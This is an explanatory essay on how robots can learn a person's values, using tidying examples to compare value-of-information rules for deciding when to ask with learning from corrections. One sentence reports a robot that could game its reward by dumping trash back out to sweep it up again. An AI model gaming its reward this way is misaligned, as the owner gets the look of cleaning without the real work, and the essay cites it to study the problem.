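# How a robot can learn what a person values and stop asking for confirmation on every action

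## What the robot has to learn and the two mistakes it can make

Reward learning is the part of robotics and artificial intelligence that studies machines that must learn what a person wants before they can do it. The usual example is a cleaning robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes one that cleans up messes in an office. It should throw out things that probably belong to nobody and set aside things that might belong to somebody, so it has to treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray cellphone. It can ask the people in the office whether they have lost anything, but perhaps only rarely.

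Amodei and colleagues treat this as a problem of scalable oversight, because someone could judge the robot's work properly but doing so every time would take too long. The proper standard for the office might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody will spend those hours, so the robot has to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a floor can look spotless even if the robot has thrown away somebody's phone. Such robots are closer to reality than they were in 2016. Startups have begun to test humanoids for home use, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026), although experts expect wider adoption to take years.

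A cellphone is an easy case, because nearly everyone wants theirs back and a camera can tell a phone from a wrapper. A concert ticket is harder, because it is a small, often creased piece of paper that looks like litter on the floor. Before the concert it is worth at least the price of the seat. Afterward, some owners would throw it away and others would keep it for decades. The robot therefore needs to know the concert date and whether the owner keeps old tickets, but the ticket shows only the date. In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) give a similar example of a business card with a piece of gum on it, which could be trash or could have sentimental value.

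Better vision does not settle such cases. Current vision-language models, which process images and text together, recognise objects and know what they are generally for. But *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that they cannot reliably infer from an object's appearance who owns it or how that person uses it. A robot told to put "my cup" back may see every cup on the table and still not know which one to pick up. One option is to give the robot the household's rules in advance. The room-tidying task in *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for robots, includes a "household memory" that specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste. This tests whether a robot can follow a household's rules, but it doesn't address how the robot would learn them if nobody had written them down.

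A person's values are also hard to write down. Lindner and Shah note that a robot rewarded each time it sweeps up trash might dump the trash back out to sweep it up again.

### Objective, belief and the assistance game

The *objective*, or reward function, is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. The robot does not know the objective at the start, so it considers a set of possible objectives and assigns each a probability. These probabilities are its *belief*, which it updates as it observes the person. Its belief before it has observed this person is the *prior*. For old concert tickets, the robot might consider two objectives, one that scores keeping them above discarding them and one that does the reverse. If it has seen many homes, it might start by giving the first a probability of 10%.

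*Inverse reinforcement learning* is working out a person's objective from their actions. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Andrew Ng and Russell gave methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. But behaviour rarely picks out one objective. Someone who leaves a ticket on a desk may treasure it, may be about to bin it, or may have forgotten it. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir gave an example with only four states in which at least three quite different objectives explain the same actions. They therefore kept a probability for every candidate objective instead of choosing one. They also proved that if a robot must act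 on these probabilities and can learn nothing more, it does best by maximising the average of the candidate objectives, each weighted by its probability.

Once a robot has inferred a person's objective, it still has to decide what to do with it. A robot that watches its owner in the morning will learn that people want coffee, but it would be no help if it wanted coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to motivate a model now usually called an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot share one objective that only the person knows. The game has a set of world states *s*, a set of actions for each player, and a rule giving the chance of each next state. A parameter θ determines the objective, and both players receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the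 robot's. Only the person observes θ, but both players know the prior over θ and see each other's actions. They try to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted.

Because the robot's payoff is whatever the person actually wants, the robot gains by learning and the person gains by teaching, without anyone programming either behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with office supplies. The person can make two items in total, paperclips or staples, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A person who slightly prefers staples might value each staple at 0.51 and each paperclip at 0.49. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, and the robot would conclude that she likes staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but a robot that understands the signal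 makes 50 of each, worth 50. Plain inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for this kind of teaching, because it expects the person to act as though no robot were watching.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is a best pair of strategies for the human and robot that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to keep the history that produced the belief. The result describes the best the two could do if they agreed on a plan beforehand, and the researchers concede that real people and robots cannot do this. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the basic asymmetry, in which the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not.

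### What counts as evidence

Deliberate demonstrations are only one source of information about an objective. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, collected the kinds that researchers had used up to then, and most have a counterpart in a tidy-up:

- actions, such as the owner putting a ticket in a drawer;
- *corrections*, meaning what the person says or does after the robot has acted wrongly, such as pushing its arm away or fishing the ticket out of the bin;
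- answers to questions and other instructions in words;
- approvals and disapprovals of something the robot has done or proposes to do;
- switching the robot off;
- the state of the room before the robot touches anything.

The last item is less obvious than the others. Jeon and colleagues remark that shoes do not line themselves up by the door, so a neat row is a sign that somebody cares about it. Lindner and Shah describe an algorithm that considers how a room could have reached its present state and looks for objectives that would explain those possible histories. If a vase is still intact in a room where someone has walked around for years, that person has probably been avoiding it. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019) adds that a vase gathers dust without any effort from anyone, so dust reveals little about what the owner wants. By the same reasoning, a ticket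 pinned above a desk is good evidence of what its owner wants, but one under the sofa provides almost none.

Jeon and colleagues propose reading every item on the list as a choice from a set of options. When the owner switches the robot off, she could have let it carry on, so the robot learns that she prefers its stopping there to whatever it was about to do. Often nobody has shown the person the options, and the robot has to guess what they were. If it guesses wrong, it can learn the wrong lesson. For example, if an owner leaves a ticket on the floor because her hands are full, a robot that assumes she could have put it in the drawer will wrongly conclude that she prefers it on the floor.

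### A model of a fallible person

People make mistakes, so the robot needs a model in which they usually, but not always, choose what is best for them. The standard one makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(choice | objective) = exp(β × value of that choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, so the robot learns nothing from her behaviour. When β is very large, she almost always takes the best option, even if it is only slightly better than the others. When the robot observes a choice, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each objective by the probability that a person with that objective would have made that choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

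Suppose an owner values either all of her old tickets or none of them, and the robot's prior that she values them is 0.10. Throwing away a worthless ticket is worth +1 to her, because the place is tidier. Throwing away one she values costs her 50, and keeping a ticket is worth 0 in either case. The robot sees her pick up a ticket and put it in a drawer. If she values tickets, she would do this almost every time. If she does not, then with β = 1 she would still do it with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e), or about 0.27, out of inattention or habit. The new probability that she values tickets is

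0.10 × 1 ÷ (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.27) ≈ 0.29.

A second ticket in the drawer raises the probability to 0.61 and a third raises it to 0.85, if the choices are independent. These values depend heavily on β. If the robot had assumed β = 5, the first ticket alone would have raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.94.

A robot can also put too much faith in the person's judgement. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations of a robot learning routes across a grid from an instructive teacher, the robot did best with a middling value of this parameter. It learned nothing if it expected her to behave randomly. If it expected perfection, it predicted the same route for many different objectives, so the teacher could not signal which one was hers.

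If the robot in the ticket example had instead seen the owner throw one ticket away, the same formula would have put the probability that she values tickets at about 3 × 10⁻²³. One discarded ticket doesn't justify that much certainty, since she may have thrown it out by accident with a handful of receipts. The model makes serious slips almost impossible, which is one of several reasons to doubt that it describes people accurately.

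### What each mistake costs

The same values can serve as the robot's payoffs. Each question also takes some of the owner's time and attention, so we subtract an *interruption penalty* of 0.5, in the same units as the objective. We assume for now that the owner answers correctly and the robot does as she says. The probability that the item is valued is *p*.

| What the robot does | Item is worthless (probability 1 − p) | Item is valued (probability p) |
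|---|---|---|
| Discards it | +1 | −50 |
| Leaves it | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, then follows the answer | +0.5 | −0.5 |

One mistake is asking a needless question. A robot that asks about a candy wrapper it would rightly have thrown away scores 0.5 instead of 1. The other mistake is discarding something the owner values, which carries the same penalty as a hundred questions. A robot that leaves everything in place avoids both mistakes but doesn't clean the room.

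The figures are illustrative. The loss is large because a ticket that has gone out with the garbage can't be recovered. It would be far smaller for a cup put in the wrong cupboard. The burden of answering a question also varies. Hu and colleagues had 18 people tidy objects while a robot learned about their belongings. Some said that questions during the task interrupted them, but 11 of the 18 ranked being asked during the task above both answering afterwards and having to start the teaching themselves.

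AI agents that operate computers for people already fail to ask necessary questions and ask unnecessary ones. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested them on requests from simulated users who left some of their requirements unsaid. On information tasks, where most of the omissions were, only two models asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of runs (GPT-6 Astra in 23.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%). The others mostly guessed. Only about a quarter of the 609 questions asked by all the models concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Users' answers can also mislead the agent, so the table's assumption that they are correct is an idealisation. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all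 four runs failed. The original request succeeded when the agent didn't ask.

How a designer scores the two mistakes can decide which robot looks better. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that ask questions while they help, divides the share of steps on which the robot helped correctly by one plus the number of questions per step. If there are 100 items on a floor and ten are valued, a robot that discards everything without asking is right 90% of the time and scores 0.9. A robot that asks about every item is always right but scores 0.5. The payoffs in the table reverse the order. The first robot gains 90 and loses 500, for a total of −410, while the second gains 90 and loses 50 for its questions, for a total of +40. The PACT score may suit a task where errors do little harm, but it counts every wrong action equally, so losing a ticket lowers the score no more than leaving a wrapper on the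 floor.

### Five ways to make the trade

Designers of interactive software have long weighed the benefit of asking a question against the burden of answering it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) connects this idea to Eric Horvitz's principles for such systems, which recommend using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while considering the burden it places on the user. In one approach, the robot asks only when the *value of information*, meaning how much better it expects to act after hearing the answer than if it acted now, outweighs the burden of the interruption, much as the robot does in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025). In another, the robot acts first and learns from corrections, as in Amin, Jiang and Singh's *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where the person demonstrates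 the right behaviour each time the robot surprises them and the robot tries to keep surprises rare. In a third, the robot learns more from each answer by generalising from a few of the owner's examples and drawing on what other people want. A fourth approach first limits how often the robot may act wrongly, and reduces questions only as far as that limit allows. The most cautious approach favours *deference*, which means leaving the decision to the person or letting the person stop an action, even when the robot is confident, because its confidence may come from *misspecification*, a model that leaves out the person's real objective or misdescribes how the person behaves.

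## The case for asking only when the answer is worth the interruption

A question helps only if the answer could change what the robot does. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer turned this idea into a calculation in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

The robot first works out how well it would do on average if it took the best action available now. Then it considers each answer the owner might give. For each one it updates its belief, picks the action that would then be best, and works out how well that action would do. It averages these results, giving more weight to the likelier answers, and subtracts the value of acting now. The difference is the value of information:

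VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) × max_a E[U(a) | y] − max_a E[U(a)]

Here q is the question, y is a possible answer, a is an action, and U(a) is the utility of that action under the owner's objective. E is the average over the robot's belief. The robot asks a question if VoI(q) is greater than the penalty c for interrupting. If several questions qualify, it asks the one whose VoI(q) exceeds c by the most. If none do, it acts without asking.

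If the robot's probabilities are accurate, the value of information is never negative, because the robot can always do what it would have done without the answer. The value is zero when every possible answer would lead to the same action.

### When to discard, ask or leave

With the ticket payoffs from the earlier table, and p again the probability that the owner values the item, the three choices are worth, on average:

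- discard: (1 − p) × 1 − p × 50 = 1 − 51p
- ask, then follow the answer: (1 − p) × 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 − p
- leave: 0

The robot does best to discard the item when p is below 0.01, ask when p is between 0.01 and 0.5, and leave the item where it is when p is above 0.5.

The robot can stop asking at the upper threshold of 60%, even though it is still very unsure, because leaving the ticket already avoids the more serious mistake. Asking could only get it permission to tidy, which is worth 1, and at 60% the person would probably say no.

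The owner's answer here is what decision theorists call perfect information. Notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, compare it to the forecast of a clairvoyant who is always correct. When p is below 1/51, the robot would discard the item without asking, so the answer is worth 50p. Above that, the robot would leave the item, so the answer is worth 1 − p. The value peaks at about 0.98, when p is close to 2%, so a robot whose owner counts an interruption as a loss of 1 would never ask about a ticket.

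More generally, if a wrong discard costs L, the lower threshold is c/L and the upper one is 1 − c. If L were 1 instead of 50, as it might be for a cup put in the wrong cupboard, both thresholds would be 50% and the robot would never need to ask.

Software made this three-way choice long before household robots did. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment without asking. To choose between acting and not acting, Horvitz assigned a utility to each option, both for when the user wants the service and for when the user doesn't. The expected utilities of acting and of not acting are straight lines when plotted against the probability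 that the user wants the service. They cross at a threshold, p*, and the system should act only above it. In the ticket example the threshold is 50/51, so a robot that could not ask should discard an item only if it is at least 98% sure that the item is worthless. If the system can also ask, there are two thresholds, and it asks when the probability falls between them.

Horvitz also recommended that a system delay an interruption until it would distract the user less, and do less when it is unsure. When LookOut could not determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar to the most likely week. A tidying robot could likewise save its questions until the owner sat down, or put tickets it was unsure about in a tray.

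### Ninety-eight questions about candy wrappers

The probability p changes with every answer. Suppose the robot starts out knowing nothing about candy wrappers. It assumes that the owner values some fraction of the wrappers in her home, and it treats every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a Beta(1,1) prior. If the robot has asked about n wrappers and she has said "discard" each time, the probability that she values the next one is

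p = 1 ÷ (n + 2).

The probability p starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3, then 1/4, and so on with each answer. The robot keeps asking about candy wrappers until p reaches 0.01, which takes 98 answers, and few owners would keep a robot that asked that often. By then it has gained 98 for tidying and lost 49 to interruptions, which is about the same as the penalty for losing one valued ticket.

The arithmetic is correct for a flat prior, which allows for the possibility that the owner keeps two or three wrappers in every hundred. At those rates, discarding without asking loses more than it gains, and only a long run of answers can rule out such rates. A robot that began with a better prior, such as one based on other people's homes, would ask far fewer questions.

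The calculation also has a fault unrelated to the prior. It is a one-step rule, meaning that the robot values an answer only for the current item and ignores what the answer would teach it about later ones. Suppose the penalty for asking were 0.6 instead of 0.5. Asking about the first wrapper would then be worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the robot would leave it on the floor. Because it hadn't asked, it would have learned nothing about wrappers, and it would leave every later one too.

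With as few as four wrappers, the robot would do better to ask. The first question loses 0.1 on average, but half the time the answer is "discard", which lowers p to 1/3 and makes the next question worth 0.07. If the robot keeps asking as long as the answers are "discard", its expected total over four wrappers is about +0.03, against 0 for leaving them all. Extra knowledge can only help with later wrappers, so a robot that looked further ahead would ask at least as often as the one-step robot and would not reduce the 98 questions.

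The one-step rule can also fail on a single item when the robot needs two answers. Suppose a phone charger is worthless only if the owner no longer has the phone it fits and nobody else at home uses the charger. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true, and the payoffs are the same as for the ticket. If the robot asks about the phone and learns that it is gone, there is still a 50% chance that someone else needs the charger, so the robot leaves it, as it would if the owner still had the phone. Neither answer alone would change what the robot does, so it values each question at zero and asks neither, even if the penalty for a question is only 0.05. Asking about the phone, and then about other users if the phone is gone, would gain 0.25 on average, for an average penalty of 0.075.

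Deciding whether a question is worth asking gets harder when a robot makes a long series of moves. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built a robot that can stop at any moment and ask a person which of two next actions is better. It values each question too pessimistically, as if it would never ask another, but it is too optimistic about its future success, which it estimates as if it will soon know what the person wants. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors may partly cancel, because where the robot is overconfident, it will probably also ask later. In simulated highway driving, their method scored higher than two alternatives while asking fewer questions, and people who tried it preferred its questions and its driving.

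### Why confidence is a poor guide

Many designers use a simpler rule of having the robot ask until its confidence passes a set level, such as 90%. Another common approach is to ask whichever question reduces the robot's uncertainty most. Researchers measure this reduction in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The table compares both rules with the value of information, using the ticket payoffs. Leaving the item always scores 0.

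| Probability she values it | Discard | Ask | Value of the answer | Information in the answer | Choice by value of information | Choice with a 90% confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +0.75 | +0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 bits | Discard | Discard |
| 2% | −0.02 | +0.48 | 0.98 | 0.14 bits | Ask | Discard |
| 5% | −1.55 | +0.45 | 0.95 | 0.29 bits | Ask | Discard |
| 30% | −14.30 | +0.20 | 0.70 | 0.88 bits | Ask | Ask |
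| 60% | −29.60 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.97 bits | Leave | Ask |

The confidence threshold can make the robot ask too little or too much. When the ticket has a 5% chance of being worth something, the robot is 95% sure it is worthless and throws it away, which loses 1.55 on average. When the chance is 60%, the robot asks even though the interruption outweighs the benefit. Raising the threshold to 99% would fix the first mistake but make the second more common, and the robot would ask far too many questions about cups and cupboards.

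Ranking questions by bits of information puts them in the wrong order. The answer at 60% carries about seven times as much information as the answer at 2%, but it is worth less than half as much to the owner. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) show that the value of information equals the information gain if the robot's payoff is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the truth. A robot that maximises information gain therefore acts as if the owner cared only about how certain the robot is.

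Information gain does have some advantages for robots that learn by asking people to compare two movements, as *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) explains. An earlier method looked for questions that would eliminate as many candidate objectives as possible. A robot using it to learn how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. That question splits the possible speeds in half, but nobody can answer it. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options is ideal under this method. Their replacement, information gain, scores a question by how unsure the robot is about the answer, minus how unsure the person would be when giving it, so it favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily.

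They also gave a stopping rule in which the robot subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's information gain and stops when even the best question scores below zero. They proved that this rule is optimal, although the robot looks only one question ahead. Information has diminishing returns in their setting, so if no question outweighs its penalty now, no series of questions will do so later. The proof does not carry over to the value of information, because two answers can be worth more together than separately, as in the charger example.

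The method's weakness is that the robot subtracts the penalty for asking from a number of bits, so somebody must decide how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth. It also gives a bit about wrappers the same weight as one about tickets. Bıyık and colleagues set the penalty by trial on 100 simulated users. In their studies with real people, 15 in simulations and 12 with a Fetch robot arm, participants found the new questions easier to answer than those of the earlier method.

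In a follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved that a robot seeking information should collect demonstrations first and ask its questions afterward. A person's choice between two options gives the robot at most one bit of information, so it makes sense to save questions for whatever the demonstrations leave unclear. The tidying robot would watch what the owner does with her tickets before asking about them.

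### Tests with language models

The formula requires the robot to list what the owner might want and predict how she would answer a question. Researchers once had to write these lists by hand for each task, but a language model can now produce them. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs no training. They asked models to give a probability to each thing a user might want and to predict the user's reply to several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. The model then asks the best question if its expected benefit exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise acts.

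Dong and colleagues tested the method in four domains: guessing an animal from a list of 100, diagnosing one of 15 conditions, recommending flights, and shopping online from requests with some details removed. A correct animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10, while every question carried the same penalty. In one diagnosis, a model with a 90% confidence threshold would have stopped after nine questions with the wrong answer, irritable bowel syndrome. The new method kept asking because the value of another answer was still 0.70, far above the penalty of 0.05, and after 13 questions it had changed its diagnosis to constipation. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions with the correct answer, an alpaca, although it was only 55% confident. Reaching the 90% threshold would have taken nine more questions.

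According to Dong and colleagues, the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings". Their tables support a weaker claim. The 1.36 gain came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the combined animal and diagnosis task at a cost of 0.05 per question, the middle of the five costs they tried. There the method scored 5.01 and the best alternative 3.65. At 0.10 the method scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a confidence threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while a model that never asked scored 0. The appendix contains three smaller shortfalls, such as 14.14 against 14.40 for a model that always used its full allowance of questions, so the count of 18 holds only if near misses count as matches. The appendix also gives the method's score in the setting with the 1.36 gain as 4.05 instead of 5.01.

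The most informative result is the loss at the highest penalty for asking. A model that correctly estimated the value of answers would do at least as well, on average, as one that never asks, so this one must have overestimated that value. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, which account for most of the stakes. The method needs no confidence threshold, but it still depends on the model estimating its own uncertainty accurately.

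Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a fuller version in September 2026. Their program, REVOIR, works in natural language and repeats the same steps at each turn:

1. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
2. It drafts candidate questions and predicts the answer to each one under each hypothesis.
3. For each predicted answer, it updates the hypotheses, plans what it would do next and estimates how satisfied the user would be.
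4. It subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, and compares the result with the value of acting now.

If the user can correct the program after it acts, the value of acting includes what the program would learn from a correction, minus the user's effort in making it.

One of their two tests was the simulated household from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025). The robot must prepare one of eight breakfasts for one of 16 simulated people. Each person has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and five or six of them apply to a typical breakfast. The robot's score is the share of relevant preferences it satisfies.

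Patel and colleagues also used a method called Reflection-DPO to train a model to ask questions. A "teacher" model that knows the person's preferences chooses an action at each step. When the "student" model would have chosen differently, it suggests a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice. If the answer makes that choice sufficiently more likely, the question goes into the training data. Otherwise the student usually learns to copy the teacher's action. Nothing in the training penalises questions, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the student asks more than it needs to.

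These are the results for people whom the systems had not encountered in training or examples:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Reasons in words before each action (ReAct) | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, with other people's preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
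| Knows the preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

For people whose preferences were among the examples, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences, against 44.1% for Reflection-DPO on the people it had trained with. REVOIR's rate was therefore 13 to 15 percentage points higher than the trained model's, with about a fifth of the questions, even though it had to ask everything before it started cooking and the other systems could ask as they went along. It even beat the robot that asked before every action. Patel and colleagues noticed that that robot wasted many of its questions on things it could have checked for itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

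The results depend on how preferences are represented as well as on the ask-or-act rule. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each small preference, such as butter over oil. Another version used the same rule but kept probabilities for whole profiles of a person. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences for new people, no better than ReAct. The penalty for asking was also too small to explain why REVOIR asked so few questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set it at 0.0005, so a question needed to raise the expected score by only 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR still stopped after about two questions, presumably because it estimated that a third would add almost nothing. Since knowing every preference gives a score of 65.5%, it may have stopped too soon. All the systems used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, so the comparison between methods matters more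 than the scores.

### When the owner can correct the robot

A wrong discard means a loss of 50 only if the ticket is gone for good. If the owner always notices and can retrieve it from the bin, her loss is only 2. Discarding is then worth 1 − 3p, and the robot should discard whenever p is below 25% instead of 1%. With the flat prior on wrappers, it would ask twice instead of 98 times.

In its second test, REVOIR again asked fewer questions when the user could correct a wrong answer. The test had it answer ambiguous questions, such as which actor played Santa in a film that has several versions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran it with the small model Llama 3.1 8B at seven settings for how much reading and writing the user would tolerate. Across those settings, it asked between 1.9 and 5.6 clarifying questions when its first answer was final, and between 1.0 and 2.7 when the user could correct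 it. The total number of questions and corrections also fell, except at the setting with the least tolerance. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were possible. One that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold went from 3.9 questions to 9.9.

When the answer was final, REVOIR scored 0.55 out of 1 with 5.6 questions, while a version that aimed for information gain scored 0.54 with up to 9.1 questions. Answering without any questions scored 0.49 and a model that had seen the correct answer scored 0.62, so the differences in quality are small, and the saving in questions is much clearer.

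Longer reasoning does not seem to replace a formula for deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer before choosing whether to ask. Above the "low" reasoning setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. They found similar trends in other reasoning models, which seem to use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to their first interpretation. This is consistent with how computer-using agents failed to ask about requirements that users had left out.

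Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did better without asking questions than the systems that asked them, because it listed the answer for every version of the film and the scoring did not penalise length. A robot can't cover every interpretation this way, because it can't both keep a ticket and throw it out.

### Simulated users and invented costs

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users. In both of REVOIR's tests, another language model played the person, with precise preferences and no fatigue. Nine people judged whether the final answers in a sample of the film-style conversations would have satisfied them, and they agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. They agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, the cases that matter most for corrections. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also made the simulated user brush off a fifth of clarification requests with replies such as "Just go with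 your best guess", and REVOIR kept its advantage over most other methods.

A wrong answer is more dangerous than a brush-off, because after a brush-off the robot can tell that it has learned nothing. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer about a ticket 5% of the time, and let p be the chance that she values the ticket. Asking is then worth 0.45 − 3.45p instead of 0.5 − p, because she will sometimes tell the robot to discard something she values. The robot should ask only when p is between about 1% and 13%, and leave the ticket where it is when p is higher. A robot that assumes perfect answers would keep asking until p reached 50%, and would lose tickets she values.

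The remaining difficulty is who sets the penalty for asking a question. Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a confidence threshold, but they chose the penalty themselves and applied the same one to every question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set limits on reading and writing in one test and used a tiny fixed penalty in the other. Myers and colleagues chose the threshold that produced the number of questions they wanted.

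In the wrapper example, the number of questions depends heavily on the cost assigned to each one. The robot asks 198 questions at a cost of 0.25 and 98 at 0.5, and under the one-step rule it asks none at 0.6. The designer must also set a value for a lost ticket before the robot knows whether this owner cares about tickets, and halving that value to 25 would cut the 98 questions to 48. With a fixed cost, the ninety-eighth interruption of the afternoon also counts as no worse than the first. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed cost is a simplification and note that the same rule would work with a more realistic cost, if someone measured one.

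An owner can say roughly how much a question bothers her compared with a cluttered floor, and her robot can apply that figure to wrappers, cups and tickets alike. This is easier than telling the robot how sure it should be before it acts, because no single threshold, such as 90% or 99%, is right for every object.

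## The case for acting first and learning from corrections

The robot that asked about 98 candy wrappers got the same answer every time. If it had thrown them away without asking, the owner would have had no reason to say anything, and it could have saved her attention for the items it got wrong. Amin and colleagues call this approach repeated inverse reinforcement learning. A robot does one task after another for the same person, and she steps in only when its actions surprise her.

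The paper splits what the person wants into two parts. One is a lasting objective, θ, which she brings to every task but can't state directly. The other is a task reward, R, which changes from task to task and which the robot knows. The person judges the result by θ + R. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ covers the principles of good driving, such as not boxing in the neighbours. For the tidying robot, R might be the benefit of clearing a particular shelf today, and θ would include how much the owner values old tickets.

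Each task has three steps:

1. The robot proposes a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation.
2. The person compares it with what she would have done. If it falls short by no more than a tolerance ε, she does nothing.
3. If it falls short by more than ε, it counts as a mistake, and she demonstrates the best policy.

The robot tries to make as few mistakes as possible, however many tasks it does.

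### Why one task is not enough

Suppose clearing a shelf is always worth 1 to the owner, and she always leaves her tickets on it. She might value a ticket at 2 or 2,000, and the robot could watch her for years without learning which. It can find out only when the task reward changes, for example when a guest needs the shelf and clearing it is worth 30.

Some differences between objectives never affect what the robot does. Amin and colleagues prove that two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every possible task exactly when they differ by the same constant in every state. For example, the robot is always in some state, so adding 5 to the reward in every state raises the average reward of every policy by 5 and leaves the robot's choices unchanged.

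For any other pair of objectives, some task distinguishes them, and the proof shows how to construct it. The task reward cancels one objective, so a person with that objective has no preference between outcomes, while a person with the other still does. A task can even distinguish an objective from its double, because the task reward stays the same size. An owner who values her ticket at 20 would give it up to clear the shelf for the guest, but an owner who values it at 40 would not.

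### Halving the range

Suppose an old ticket is worth 20 to the owner, but the robot knows only that its value is between 0 and 64. The robot acts as if the value were the midpoint of that range, and discards the ticket only if clearing its spot is worth more than that. The tolerance ε is 1.

| Possible values | Midpoint | Worth of clearing the spot | Robot's choice | Owner's choice | Shortfall |
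|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 64 | 32 | 1 | Keep | Keep | 0 |
| 0 to 64 | 32 | 25 | Keep | Discard | 5 |
| 0 to 32 | 16 | 18 | Discard | Keep | 2 |
| 16 to 32 | 24 | 22 | Keep | Discard | 2 |
| 16 to 24 | 20 | Any amount | Same as owner's | Same as robot's | 0 |

The robot learns nothing from the first task, because it makes the right choice. From each mistake, it learns which side of the midpoint the true value is on, which halves the range. In this example, the midpoint equals the true value after three mistakes. For any other value in the range, the robot would make at most five. After five mistakes, the midpoint is within 1 of the true value, so no later error can exceed the tolerance, no matter how many tickets the robot handles.

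### The ellipsoid algorithm

Most objectives weigh several features at once, such as an item's age, its resale value and who gave it to the owner. With d features, each possible objective is a point in d-dimensional space, and the centre of a region takes the place of the midpoint of a range. Amin and colleagues use the ellipsoid algorithm, a method from linear programming:

1. Assume that every feature has a weight between −1 and 1, and enclose all such objectives in the smallest possible ellipsoid, which is a stretched sphere.
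2. In each task, act as if the centre of the ellipsoid, c, were the person's objective.
3. If she isn't surprised, leave the ellipsoid as it is.
4. After a mistake, compare the features of her choice, x_H, with those of the robot's choice, x_R. Keep only the objectives θ for which (θ − c) · (x_H − x_R) ≥ 0. This cuts the ellipsoid in half through its centre.
5. Enclose the remaining half in a new ellipsoid, again as small as possible, and return to step 2.

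The cut never removes the person's real objective. If c were her objective, the robot's choice would be at least as good as hers, but under her real objective, her choice is better by more than ε. The task reward is the same in both comparisons, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and shows that her real objective lies on the side the robot keeps.

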